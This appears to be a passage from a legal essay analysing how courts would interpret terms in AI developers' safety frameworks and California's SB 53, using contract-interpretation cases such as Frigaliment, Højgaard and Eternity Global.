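Some definitions don't help a court interpret the term. The federal pensions statute ERISA defines an employee as "any individual employed by an employer". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), the Supreme Court called this definition completely circular and instead used the traditional legal test, which depends largely on how much control the hiring party has over the work. A framework that defined "adequate safeguards" as safeguards adequate to the risk would have the same defect. The court would have to look for the meaning elsewhere, starting with the rest of the document.

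More often, a definition contains another word that the parties can dispute, such as "basic" in OpenAI's definition of "novice". Such a definition can still decide some cases. The Second Circuit noted in the Travelers part of its opinion that a contract may be ambiguous when applied to one set of facts and clear when applied to another. A developer could therefore lose a case about a user who plainly meets its definition of "novice", even if the definition is unclear for other users.

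A definition that begins with "means" is usually complete, whereas "including" or "for example" normally introduces illustrations. The Supreme Court treated "including" this way in *Federal Land Bank v. Bismarck Lumber* (1941). A model can therefore reach OpenAI's High cybersecurity threshold by removing bottlenecks in a way that OpenAI did not list. Courts will still tend to read the general words as covering things of roughly the same kind and seriousness as the examples. Anthropic gives undergraduate degrees as an example of a basic technical background, which makes it harder for the company to argue that only people with laboratory experience have one.

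A definition read literally can also cover too much. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), a woman had spread irritating chemicals on the car door and mailbox of her husband's lover, who suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Prosecutors charged her under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The statute's definition of a chemical weapon, read literally, covered the chemicals. The Supreme Court read it more narrowly, mainly to protect the balance between federal and state power, but also because nobody would ordinarily describe what she did as using a chemical weapon. The federalism concern would not arise under a safety framework, but a court could apply similar reasoning about ordinary meaning to "known biological or chemical threats". A toxic gas made by mixing household cleaners is a known chemical threat, but OpenAI's High threshold concerns severe harm, so a judge would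 probably read the phrase as covering only threats of that severity.

### When a test is wrong

A definition or technical method can also conflict with something else the same party promised. The best-known recent example is *MT Højgaard v E.ON*, which involved a large technical error.

In 2006, the energy company E.ON invited bids to build the foundations of two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth between England and Scotland, and required them to comply with J101, an international design standard. One formula in J101 used a value for the height of surface irregularities on rolled steel that was wrong by a factor of about ten, so anyone who used the formula would greatly overestimate the strength of the foundations. Hill Dickinson's *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON* reports that the contractor, MT Højgaard, complied with J101 and was not negligent, but that soon after completion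 the grouted connections began to fail and parts of the structures slipped down their supporting piles.

Repairs cost €26.25 million. A separate paragraph in E.ON's technical requirements stated that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of twenty years in every aspect without planned replacement". The High Court held the contractor liable under that paragraph. The Court of Appeal reversed because it thought the twenty-year requirement was inconsistent with other parts of the contract, including the duty to follow J101, and that those parts should prevail. In August 2017 the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the contractor's liability, according to its press summary of the judgment, *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017).

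The Supreme Court did not have to decide whether the contractor had guaranteed that the foundations would last twenty years or only that the design could be expected to last that long, because the design failed both tests. It found no real conflict between the duty to follow the specified design and the duty to meet the twenty-year criterion. The contract expressly made the technical requirements a minimum and made the contractor responsible for identifying where a more rigorous design was needed. In general, a contractor that agrees to meet a criterion takes the risk that the specified design cannot meet it. The law firm Bird & Bird (2017) read the case to mean that the more rigorous of two inconsistent standards applies. That is a little too strong as a general rule, since the Supreme Court said that each case depends on its own facts.

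A developer's safety tests resemble J101, and its capability threshold resembles the twenty-year requirement. Suppose a developer commits to extra safeguards for any model that can break into well-defended systems without human help. It tests each model on 100 hacking tasks and treats a score below 50 as evidence that the model is below the threshold. One model scores 30, but only because the test software stops each attempt after an hour. Outside researchers later give the model a day for each task, and it breaks into well-defended systems.

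On the reasoning in *Højgaard*, the score of 30 would not settle whether the model had reached the threshold, because the developer committed to safeguards for models with an ability and this model had it. The rule in *United States v. Spearin* (1918) would do little for an AI developer that relied on a faulty test. In that case, a contractor had followed the government's plans for relocating a sewer at a dry dock, and the US Supreme Court held that he was not responsible for defects in the plans. The rule puts the risk of a bad specification on the party who supplied it, and here that party is the developer, which usually designs or chooses its own tests.

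The contractor in *Højgaard*, however, had promised a result. In a safety framework, a developer mostly promises to respond to a model's abilities, and it cannot respond to an ability it has no way of knowing about. A court might therefore hold that the duty to add safeguards arose only when the developer knew, or with competent testing would have known, what the model could do. On that reading, a careful developer whose test happened to miss an ability would not be in breach on the day of release, but would be in breach if it left the model unchanged after receiving the researchers' results. This seems the most sensible reading of a commitment that does not address the point. It is less strict than *Højgaard*, in which even a careful contractor had to pay.

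The developer can also make the commitment depend on a test result, as in "if our evaluations show that a model can do X." A claimant would then have to argue that the evaluation was too poor to count as an evaluation. If the framework instead lets an internal body decide whether a model has reached the threshold, the dispute is about how closely a court may review that body's decision.

### Explanations after the event

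When a definition is ambiguous, the developer will often explain what it meant. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.3-Codex, in a note on the "intended meaning" of a safeguards clause. How much weight such an explanation deserves depends mostly on when the developer gave it and who could have known about it.

A company's undisclosed intention carries little weight, for the reasons Learned Hand gave in *Hotchkiss*, but it may still be admissible to help explain the company's actions. According to Casebriefs' *SR International Business Insurance Co. v. World Trade Center Properties, LLC*, a student summary of the 2006 opinion, the Second Circuit accepted that a party's private understanding can shed light on its outward actions. For instance, if OpenAI's staff privately believed that a model had reached High, that belief could help explain why they ordered stronger security for it, but it would not change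 the definition of High.

Statements made before a dispute are better evidence than statements made once money depends on the answer. On 3 August 2001, a vice president of Willis, Silverstein's broker, wrote to another broker that "other players have signed binders based on WilProp". He had no reason then to favour the insurers. The Second Circuit found his statement consistent with the rest of the negotiations. In October, after the attacks, he sent Hartford a fax saying they had discussed using the Travelers form. Hartford did not reply, and Silverstein argued that its silence showed agreement. The court called the fax irrelevant because nothing either side wrote in October could change the contract in force on 11 September. It added that silence does not count as assent unless it would tend to mislead the other side.

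AI developers often explain their reading of a commitment in the report they publish with a new model. If nobody objects, the developer may later claim that the public accepted its reading. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, that silence would prove very little, because most readers have no relationship with the company and no reason to think they need to reply.

Course of performance can carry much more weight than an explanation because it is what a party actually did under the text before the dispute. Under the *Restatement*, courts give this conduct "great weight" if there were repeated occasions for performance and the other party knew what was being done, had a chance to object, and accepted it without objection. The California Supreme Court relied on the same idea in *Crestview Cemetery Association v. Dieden* (1960), on the common-sense ground that actions speak louder than words.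 English courts are stricter. In *Schuler v Wickman* (1974), the House of Lords refused to interpret a contract by the parties' later conduct, partly because the contract's meaning could then change after signing.

A company's own conduct can count in its favour in an American contract case, but only if the other side knew about it and accepted it. Suppose a bank's contract requires an AI supplier to run "full safety testing" before each update. Before each of the first eight updates, the supplier sends the bank a list of its tests. No list includes a test for biological risks, and the bank doesn't object. If the bank objects to the ninth update, the supplier has a good argument that "full" did not include biological tests. It would not have that argument if it had run the same tests but sent the bank nothing.

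The rule is harder to apply to a public framework, because the developer acts alone and the Attorney General, who enforces SB 53, has not negotiated anything. A court might give some weight to a consistent public practice that the Attorney General's Office knew about and did not challenge for years. It would probably give that practice less weight than in a contract case, because a regulator may not challenge a company simply because the regulator is short of staff. SB 53 is also too new for much of a practice to have developed.

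The same conduct is more useful to the claimant. If a developer has treated a certain test result as reaching a threshold for three models, and tightened its security each time, it will have trouble explaining why the same result on a fourth model falls short. Tightening security was expensive, and people seldom accept a costly obligation they don't believe they have. The developer can reply that it was only being cautious, but this is much more convincing if it said so publicly at the time.

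### The GPL and its authors

*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a case in Orange County, California, involves many of these kinds of evidence. It concerns the GNU General Public License version 2 (GPLv2), a standard free-software licence that, like a safety framework, one organisation wrote for the world at large. A company that distributes a program under GPLv2 must also provide or offer the source code, the human-readable form that programmers edit. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a nonprofit that defends free-software licences, bought Vizio smart TVs containing such programs and sued in October 2021, claiming that Vizio had not provided the code.

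GPLv2 defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making modifications. It then says that complete source code "means all the source code for all modules it contains", together with certain other files and "the scripts used to control compilation and installation". The dispute was about "installation". In a written answer during the case, SFC had claimed that Vizio should deliver files that would let a person of ordinary skill install the software on the same device, with all the features of the original program retained.

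On 23 December 2025, Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court ruled for Vizio on this point in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025). She found the licences unambiguous. Read as a whole, they require Vizio to provide code that others can obtain, modify and use in other applications, but not to let users reinstall the software on its TVs in a way that keeps every feature or keeps the TVs working properly. She reasoned that the licences could easily have included such a duty, and called the absence of any such language "dispositive".

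The next day, Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC) objected in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025) that it had never claimed the TVs must keep working properly after a user installs modified software. It said it would still claim the installation scripts. This narrower reading of the ruling is plausible, since the definition expressly includes the scripts and Judge Leal did not hold otherwise. But SFC's written answer had asked for more than the scripts, and she was entitled to rely on what SFC had claimed in the case.

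The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which wrote and publishes the GPL, is not a party to the case, but both sides treat it as the authority on the licences in their filings, according to a May 2026 news report, *Yearslong fight over users' right to tweak smart TV software heads to trial*. The FSF's executive director gave a deposition in May 2025. Vizio also relied on the FSF's later version 3 of the GPL, which expressly requires reinstallation information for certain products. Vizio argued that version 2 did not require this information because it has no such wording. Vizio also cited SFC's past public statements as admissions. SFC relied on how its own representatives and others in the free-software community understood the words.

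Judge Leal recorded these arguments but based her conclusion on the text of version 2. She also quoted the California rule that a court must provisionally consider extrinsic evidence before deciding that a contract is unambiguous. She did not explain in her order why the community's understanding failed to make SFC's reading at least reasonable, and this omission seems the part most open to criticism on appeal.

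The FSF's intention mattered more to whether SFC could sue at all. In December 2023, the court refused to dismiss the case without a trial, which left open whether SFC could enforce the licences as a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone the contracting parties intended to benefit (DLA Piper, *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue*, 2024). In March 2024, it found that Vizio had evidence that the FSF did not intend third parties to enforce the licence, which made the parties' intent a question for trial. On 4 December 2025, Judge Leal issued a tentative ruling, which is not final, that Vizio owed SFC the source code. FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reported that the trial set for January 2026 was postponed because another trial overran, and PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that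 could shake the smart TV ad* gave a new date of 10 August 2026.

A trial judge's order does not bind other California courts, so the December ruling is useful mainly as an example. It suggests that a claimant cannot easily turn one word in a definition, such as "installation", into a duty that appears nowhere else in the document. It also suggests that courts can use later versions of a document as evidence about earlier ones. If a developer adds an express duty to test models it uses only internally, it could argue, as Vizio did, that the earlier version contained no such duty. The claimant would answer that the developer had only clarified an existing duty, and a public statement saying so at the time of the change would strongly support that answer.

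An AI developer's explanations of its framework deserve more suspicion than the FSF's explanations of its licence. The FSF wrote the licence for other people to use and has no money at stake in Vizio's televisions, while a developer explaining its own framework is usually arguing that it complied.

### The "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google gave such an explanation of the everyday word "experimental" in 2025. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro under that label on 25 March, and within days anyone could use the model free of charge. Google did not publish a model card, a document that summarises a model's testing and limitations, until 16 April. Before then, Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no card yet because Google considered the release experimental, and that the company planned to publish one when the model became generally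 available. She said Google had already done safety testing.

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. This was a voluntary pledge to assess the risks of frontier models, including before deploying them, and to be open with the public about how it did so. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking this pledge. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

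No court has considered the dispute, and the Seoul pledge is not legally binding. If a court had to interpret "deploying" in the pledge, Google would probably lose on the meaning of the word. The pledge does not define it, and in ordinary English, as in software engineering, a company has deployed a program when the public is using it. Engineers would usually describe a public beta as deployed, even though they distinguish experimental and beta releases from finished ones. The version of Google's own *Frontier Safety Framework* then in force made that distinction by requiring a review before "general availability deployment". The words "general availability" would be unnecessary if "deployment" already excluded experimental releases.

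Google's earlier conduct would not have helped it much either. TechCrunch reported in April 2025 that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was already generally available. If Google had consistently published cards at general availability, that would have given some support to its explanation, but the missing card suggested that the company was late with its documentation.

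Even if a court rejected Google's reading of the word, Google might not have broken the pledge. It promised to assess risks before deployment, and Doshi said that the testing had been done. The duty to be open has no deadline, so a claimant would have to argue that three weeks was too long. The complaint fits better with a separate promise Google made to the White House in 2023, when it agreed to publish reports on all significant new "public releases" within the scope of that promise. It would be hard to argue that a model anyone could use for free had not been released to the public.

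SB 53 now defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. If Google repeated the 2025 release today, the label "experimental" would not settle whether it had deployed the model. The company would have to show that it had opened the model to the public mainly to evaluate it. Requests for feedback would be some evidence of that purpose, but selling access to subscribers who used the model for ordinary work would be evidence against it.

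## Prove what a term means in the trade

If a developer leaves a term undefined, or defines it with another word that the parties dispute, the next place to look is the field the term comes from. Lawyers call a field's regular way of using a word a "trade usage," and either party can ask the court to read the term that way.

### When a court will listen

California courts hear evidence of usage before they decide whether it counts. In 1960, the contractor Thomas Drayage agreed to replace the metal cover of a steam turbine for Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), and to indemnify the utility against property damage connected with the work. The cover fell on the turbine, and repairs cost about $25,000. Thomas Drayage offered to prove, from statements by PG&E's agents and the utility's conduct under similar contracts, that both sides meant the clause to cover only other people's property. The trial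 court remarked that the wording was typical of clauses limited to other people's property, but ruled that its plain language also covered the turbine and refused to hear the evidence.

In *Pacific Gas & E. Co. v. G. W. Thomas Drayage etc. Co.* (1968), the California Supreme Court reversed the trial court's judgment. Chief Justice Traynor reasoned that a judge who finds words plain is relying on personal experience of the language, which the parties may not share. Evidence is admissible if it is relevant to prove a meaning to which the words are "reasonably susceptible", so a trial judge may admit it provisionally and strike it out later. Traynor listed usages that California courts had already accepted, including a lease in which "ton" meant 2,240 pounds, although a statute set the ton at 2,000, and a division of mining claims in which "north" meant magnetic north.

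New York judges look at the text first. *W.W.W. Associates, Inc. v. Giancontieri* (Kaye, 1990) concerned a land sale that "either party" could cancel if a lawsuit over the land was still unresolved on 1 June 1987. The buyer swore that the clause was for its benefit alone, and the sellers did not contradict this. The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, still let the sellers cancel, because outside evidence cannot create an ambiguity in a clear and complete document. In *MAK Technology Holdings Inc. v. Anyvision Interactive Technologies Ltd* (2024), Cannataro repeated that ambiguity is a question of law for the court.

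The two states are closer on technical terms than these cases suggest. In *Eternity Global Master Fund Ltd. v. Morgan Guar. Trust Co*, Jacobs (2004) applied New York law for the federal Second Circuit appeals court. He asked whether a term could have more than one meaning to a reasonably intelligent person who knew the customs and terminology of the trade. A judge who follows that test has to learn the trade's vocabulary before deciding whether the text is ambiguous.

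California and New York still differ on private understandings between the parties. Suppose an AI supplier and a bank agreed by email that "novice" in their contract meant a person with no laboratory training. A California judge would read the emails before ruling on the word, while a New York judge would first decide whether "novice" was ambiguous to someone who knew the field, and might never consider the emails. Evidence that biosecurity researchers generally use "novice" that way would be relevant in both states.

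Both rules exist to stop a party from rewriting a contract through testimony. A public framework isn't a contract with the Attorney General, so a court hearing an SB 53 claim would have less reason to exclude the evidence.

### What counts as a usage, and whom it binds

Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute that the states have adopted with variations, defines a usage of trade as a practice with enough "regularity of observance" in a place, vocation or trade to justify expecting people to follow it in the transaction at hand. Section 222 of the *Restatement* has nearly the same test and is more useful for AI commitments because it covers contracts generally, while the UCC covers only certain commercial transactions, such as sales of goods.

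A party that relies on a trade usage must prove as a matter of fact that the usage exists and how far it extends, usually through witnesses who work in the trade. If the trade has written the usage down in a code, the judge interprets the code as a matter of law. Under the UCC, express terms prevail over a usage when a court cannot reasonably reconcile the two, so a developer could not rely on a conflicting industry usage to escape its own clear definition.

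A trade usage binds people who work in the trade and outsiders who know or have reason to know of the usage. Under Section 220 of the *Restatement*, it applies only if neither party had reason to know that the other was using the word in a different sense. If a customer's lawyer wrote to the supplier before signing that she took "deploy" to include internal use, the supplier could not later hold the customer to a narrower industry meaning.

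Under an 1872 New York decision, a usage that a party did not know about counted only if it was so long established, well known and universal that a court could presume the parties had contracted with it in mind. The UCC's drafters later dropped the age requirement, and their official comment accepts new usages and those that most decent dealers follow, even if some dissidents do not. Anyone trying to prove a usage in AI safety needs the newer rule, because the first safety frameworks date from 2023. New York courts may still apply something closer to the old test to contracts outside the UCC.

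### The meaning of "chicken"

The most famous American case on trade usage shows how hard such a usage can be to prove. In May 1957, B.N.S. International Sales, a New York company, agreed to sell frozen "chicken" to Frigaliment, a Swiss importer, in birds of 1½ to 2 pounds and 2½ to 3 pounds. The larger birds in the first shipment were stewing chickens. Frigaliment sued, arguing that "chicken" meant a young bird suitable for broiling and frying. In *Frigaliment Importing Co. v. B.N.S. Int'l Sales Corp* (1960), Judge Friendly found the word ambiguous on its own because dictionaries gave both meanings, then examined the evidence piece by piece.

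Friendly started with the contract. Frigaliment pointed out that the smaller birds could only be young, and argued that the larger ones must be too. Friendly was not persuaded, because a seller could fill an order for apples in two sizes with two different kinds of apple.

The negotiations did not help the buyer either. The buyer's cables were mostly in German but used the English word "chicken". The buyer said it chose the English word because the German *Huhn* includes stewing chickens. But the seller's secretary, Ernest Bauer, testified that he had asked the man who brought him the buyer's first cable what kind of chickens it wanted. The man answered "any kind of chickens" and, when Bauer asked whether the cable meant *Huhn*, said yes. Friendly held that the buyer could not rely on the cable to define "chicken" and also disown the interpretation of the man it had entrusted with the cable.

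The buyer, Frigaliment, relied on a trade usage, but the seller was new to the poultry business. Frigaliment therefore had to prove either that the seller actually knew of the usage or that the usage was so widely known that the court could infer knowledge. There was no proof of actual knowledge, so the claim depended on how widely known the usage was.

Three witnesses supported the buyer:

- Strasser, who bought poultry for a chain of Swiss cooperatives, said he would understand "chicken" to mean a broiler. In his own contracts, however, he wrote "broiler" when he wanted one and "fowl" when he wanted an older bird.
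- Niesielowski worked for a company that had supplied the stewing chickens. He said the word excluded them, but when the seller had ordered "chickens", he had asked whether it wanted fowl or frying chickens.
- Dates worked for the publisher of a daily poultry market report, and said the trade meaning was broilers and fryers. Several published price lists also separated "chicken" from "fowl".

Friendly thought the price lists would have been impressive if nothing had contradicted them. But the operator of a processing plant testified for the seller that everything except a goose, a duck and a turkey was a chicken. Another witness said "chicken" covered all the classes, and a food inspector said he followed the Department of Agriculture's classification, which listed "hen or stewing chicken or fowl" as a class of chicken. Because the contract called for "Grade A, Government Inspected" birds,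 Friendly saw force in the argument that it used the government's regulations to define its terms, even though it never mentioned their definition of chicken.

The price also supported the seller's interpretation. Larger broilers cost 35 to 37 cents a pound, and the contract price was 33 cents. Frigaliment must have expected the seller to make some profit, and the seller could do that with stewing chickens at 30 cents but not with broilers. Frigaliment let the second shipment go ahead after the first delivery, but Friendly gave this little or no weight because Frigaliment had protested at once and consistently.

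Frigaliment lost because it had the burden of proving that "chicken" had a narrower meaning that excluded stewing chickens, and its evidence fell short. The court did not hold that "chicken" always includes them. The seller's own belief would not have mattered if it had been only private, but it matched a dictionary meaning, the regulations, some trade usage, market conditions and what the buyer's spokesman had said.

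A claimant against an AI developer could lose in the same way. OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds refer to "hardened" targets. The Attorney General might argue that security engineers call a system hardened once it has all its software updates, while OpenAI might argue that they reserve the word for systems with special defences. If the engineers disagreed as the poultry traders did, the Attorney General would fail to prove the broader meaning as a trade usage and would need another argument for it. An engineer's testimony for the broader meaning would carry less weight, as Strasser's did, if she always wrote "fully patched" in her own reports.

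*Frigaliment* also shows that a loose reference to a government list can be evidence of what a term means. OpenAI's "CDC Class A" misnames the category but still points to one official list, which is better evidence than a virologist's personal view of which germs are most dangerous.

### When 49.5 per cent is 50

Trade usage can change even the meaning of a number. In March 1930, Roscoe Hurst sold the Seattle company W. J. Lake about 350 tons of horse meat scraps with "minimum 50% protein" at $50 a ton, with $5 a ton off for any that tested at "less than 50%". Lake took the discount on 140 tons that tested between 49.53 and 49.96 per cent. Hurst sued for the $700 difference, claiming that traders in meat scraps treated anything from 49.5 to 50 per cent as 50. He did not contest the discount on another 29 tons, which tested at 48.66 per cent.

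In *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc* (1932), Justice Rossman of the Oregon Supreme Court held that traders may prove the trade meaning of a term even if it looks perfectly clear. Several of his examples involved the word "thousand". In one, 2,500 shingles fulfilled a contract for 4,000, because the lumber trade counted two packs of a certain size as a thousand. In an English case about a rabbit warren, 19,200 rabbits counted as 16,000, because local people took a thousand to mean a hundred dozen. Lake had won in the trial court without a hearing of evidence, so the Supreme Court had to assume that the trade usage in dispute existed and that both sides knew of it.

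Lake argued that the word "minimum" ruled out any trade usage of rounding up. Rossman replied that, on the assumed facts, "minimum 50 per cent protein" was itself the trade term. If a term's literal words could override its trade meaning, no trade term could mean anything other than what its words literally say.

The case then went to trial, and Hurst proved the usage with evidence that Justice Campbell (1934) described in *Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co*. A chemical engineer testified that nobody could measure protein in organic matter more closely than six-tenths of one per cent, which explains why traders would tolerate half a point. A buyer with 25 years at a large meat packer said the half-point allowance was customary. Lake's manager had written to Hurst that scraps at 49.5 per cent counted as "50% protein", but that he had put "minimum" in the contract to exclude the allowance.

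That was a good argument, because a buyer could hardly have made the number more exact without mentioning the usage. Lake lost partly because the appeal court did not reweigh the evidence and partly because the 1932 ruling bound that court. *Hurst* is therefore better authority for hearing evidence of a usage than for expecting the usage to override a stated number.

AI test scores raise the same measurement problem. A framework might require extra safeguards for any model that completes "at least 50%" of a set of hacking tasks, and a model might score 49.6% on a test whose results vary by three points between runs. A claimant who argues that trade usage makes 49.6% count as 50% would need witnesses to testify that AI developers regularly treat such scores that way. Without that testimony, a court would probably apply the threshold as written, though it might still ask whether one run of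 the test was enough.

### "Restructuring" in the derivatives trade

*Eternity Global* is a closer match for AI frameworks, because the contracts had detailed definitions and the parties still disagreed. Eternity, an investment fund, held Argentine bonds in 2001 and feared the government would default. It bought three credit default swaps, worth a total of $14 million, from Morgan Guaranty and JPMorgan Chase. The buyer of such a swap pays a regular fee, and if a specified "credit event" happens, the seller must take the bonds and pay their full face value.

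That November, Argentina offered bondholders a "voluntary debt exchange". They could swap their bonds for loans that paid at least 30% less interest over a longer period, with certain tax revenues as security. Eternity claimed that this was a restructuring, one of the four credit events in its contracts. The bank disagreed. It did accept that Argentina's suspension of debt payments on 24 December was a credit event, and it settled the two swaps still running. The third swap, for $3 million, had expired a week earlier, so Eternity could recover on it only if the exchange counted as a restructuring.

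The contracts incorporated definitions published by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA). Under those definitions, a debt exchange could be a restructuring if it was a "mandatory transfer". The trial judge looked up "mandatory" in a law dictionary, found that it meant "required", and dismissed the claim because the exchange was voluntary.

The Second Circuit reversed on the contract claim and sent it back to the trial court without settling what "mandatory transfer" meant. The dictionary did not show what the phrase meant in the derivatives industry, and the trial judge had taken no evidence about that. It was plausible that buyers of credit protection counted an exchange as mandatory if bondholders had no realistic economic choice. The definition also did not settle whose point of view determined whether an exchange was mandatory, and Argentina's own label for its exchange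 was self-serving. Jacobs gave some weight to a draft ISDA guide, never formally issued, under which the phrase did not rule out optional exchanges.

Euromoney's *Damned if it is an event and damned if it isn't* reported that two hedge funds, one of them Eternity, were suing JPMorgan for saying that the exchange was not a credit event, while a Korean investment company was suing the bank for saying that the exchange was one. The contracts may have been worded differently, but a party that reads similar words in opposite ways, depending on who owes the money, will struggle to persuade a court that those words have one settled meaning in its trade. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it told European regulators that a model had reached a threshold but told California that the model had not.

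### Whether AI developers share meanings

The strongest evidence of a common vocabulary is the structure of developers' safety frameworks. METR's survey found twelve developers with frameworks built around capability thresholds. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that nine of the twelve monitor two to four areas of risk, typically from a short list of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A witness could fairly testify that in this field a "capability threshold" is a level of ability that triggers some response. A developer that published one and later called it a mere research goal would contradict that usage.

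There is much less agreement on where any particular threshold lies. The biology thresholds of three large developers look similar but have different parts:

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance beyond the tools of 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
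| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | "Significant" help | Making and using weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage |
| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough to add expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI | Harm "at severe scale" |

All three developers are concerned with weapons help for people who lack expertise or funding. A court could treat this as a shared concept, which people in the field often call "uplift". But that would not establish that "meaningful" help to OpenAI is the same amount as "significant" help to Anthropic. Google DeepMind also describes the people by their resources rather than their training, so a virologist with few resources might fall within its threshold but outside OpenAI's.

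A claimant would have slightly more evidence of trade meaning in cybersecurity. Stelling and colleagues reproduce a threshold from Meta's framework that covers the automated takeover of a corporate network protected to best-practice standards. Meta gives full software updates and multi-factor authentication as examples of that protection. The Attorney General could cite this as evidence of what OpenAI meant by "reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI would reply that Meta was describing a different level of defence, and that one competitor's example is not a regular practice. OpenAI would probably be right, but the example would still help show that the Attorney General's reading was reasonable.

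Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, for an earlier version of its policy. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

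The scores measure how much each framework specifies, so two vague frameworks could still use a word in the same sense. But a usage has to have some content, and it would be hard to prove an industry meaning of "acceptable" risk when hardly any company has defined the term in writing. The researchers also accept that reasonable evaluators might disagree about whether an ambiguous passage meets one of their criteria, and a developer's lawyer would certainly cite that concession in court.

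AI safety does not yet have anything as authoritative as ISDA's definitions. The industry's nearest equivalent to ISDA is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and which has published papers on the common elements of safety frameworks. These papers could help a claimant even if no developer had formally adopted them, as the draft ISDA guide helped Eternity. A definition from one of the papers would carry much more weight if a framework incorporated it.

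The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more formal. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, and they must all assess certain categories of risk. Meta declined to sign. The Code will probably make the frameworks more alike, but developers still set their own risk tiers, so it does not give "High" a common meaning. A California court could use the Code much as Friendly used the poultry regulations, especially if the developer's framework referred to it. Otherwise the Code would be weaker evidence, because regulators and independent experts shaped it and it may not reflect how developers already used the words.

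A developer may also try to present a common failing as a usage. Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without one, although xAI's framework promised to share evaluation results. If such lapses became common, a company might claim that in the AI trade a promise to publish results allows for delay. It would have to show that people in the trade regarded late publication as keeping the promise. Evidence that many companies were late would not be enough, particularly if researchers and legislators had complained each time.

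### Borrowed and coined terms

The meaning of a borrowed term is easier to prove, because an older trade already uses it. "Zero-day exploit" has been a working term in computer security for decades, and OpenAI could hardly deny knowing the usage, since it employs security engineers. Most disputes would be about borderline cases. Some engineers call a flaw a zero-day only while the software's maker is unaware of it, and others do so until the maker releases a fix. If the maker learns of a flaw on Monday and fixes it on Friday, an attack that a model writes on Wednesday is a zero-day exploit only in the second sense. A claimant who needed that sense would have to prove that it was the usual one, or find support for it in the rest of the framework. Either sense would cover an attack on a flaw that nobody had reported.

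A term can also change meaning when a new field borrows it. In computer security, a red team is a group that attacks an organisation, with permission, to test its defences. AI developers use "red-teaming" for attempts to make a model behave dangerously. A claimant might argue that the word now includes an open-ended search for unknown dangers. The frameworks give this little support, since Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve developers commits to a process for identifying new areas of risk. Amazon and G42 suggest only that red-teaming may reveal new risks. A court would probably hold that a promise of red-teaming means adversarial testing for the risks the framework names, unless the developer wrote something broader.

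Coined terms that only one company uses have no trade usage behind them. Anthropic's consistent use of "ASL-3" may show what the company meant by the term, but it doesn't establish a trade practice. Outsiders who discuss ASL-3 mostly repeat Anthropic's definition, so they add little to it.

That could change if other companies began to use the term in their own contracts. A data-centre operator might, for example, promise a hospital "ASL-3 security" for a medical model that Anthropic had nothing to do with. Neither party would have written the definition, and if the contract didn't say which version of Anthropic's policy applied, the court would have good reason to ask what data-centre operators generally understand by the phrase. RAND's security levels are already used outside RAND, but Google DeepMind adopted them without the concrete benchmarks, so "Security Level 2" still doesn't have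 one agreed meaning.

### Holding the public to a developer's usage

Companies in the AI industry should expect courts to hold them to its usages. In the second *Hurst* appeal, Campbell held that a court could presume Lake knew the usage because of its time in the meat-scraps business. A cloud company that trains its own models would be in the same position. A hospital buying its first AI system is more like the poultry seller in *Frigaliment*, which was new to the trade and could rely on its ignorance of any usage that was not generally known.

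Ordinary users are further outside the trade than either of them. To hold a user to an industry meaning, a developer would have to show that the user knew it or had reason to know it, and very few people read safety frameworks. But the user can hold the developer to its own trade's usage, because the developer knows it. Under section 220 of the *Restatement*, if a user understood "zero-day" as security engineers do, a court would treat the developer as having known that the user meant this.

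The developer's best answer is section 1645 of California's Civil Code, because its rule on technical words has no express exception for readers outside the profession. The rule causes little trouble for a purely technical term like "zero-day", which has no other meaning to the public, but it is harder to apply to everyday words that a trade uses differently. Using the bricklaying trade's meaning of "thousand" may be fair between a bricklayer and a builder, but a householder would expect "a thousand bricks" to mean 1,000.

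OpenAI promises in the Preparedness Framework to "halt further development" in certain circumstances. Suppose OpenAI proved that all the large developers took those words to permit small adjustments to an existing model. A court might well read the words that way in a contract between OpenAI and another AI company. In a deception claim, the usage would not protect OpenAI if reasonable consumers expected all development to stop, for the same reason that the scientific sense of "biodegradable" did not protect ECM. The outcome of an SB 53 claim is less certain, because a court might assume that an informed outsider knows some of the industry's vocabulary. But the act requires developers to publish their frameworks so that people outside the industry can check what they do, and a court would probably refuse to read an ordinary English word in a sense that only the developers knew.

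## Use expert witnesses on meaning and measurement

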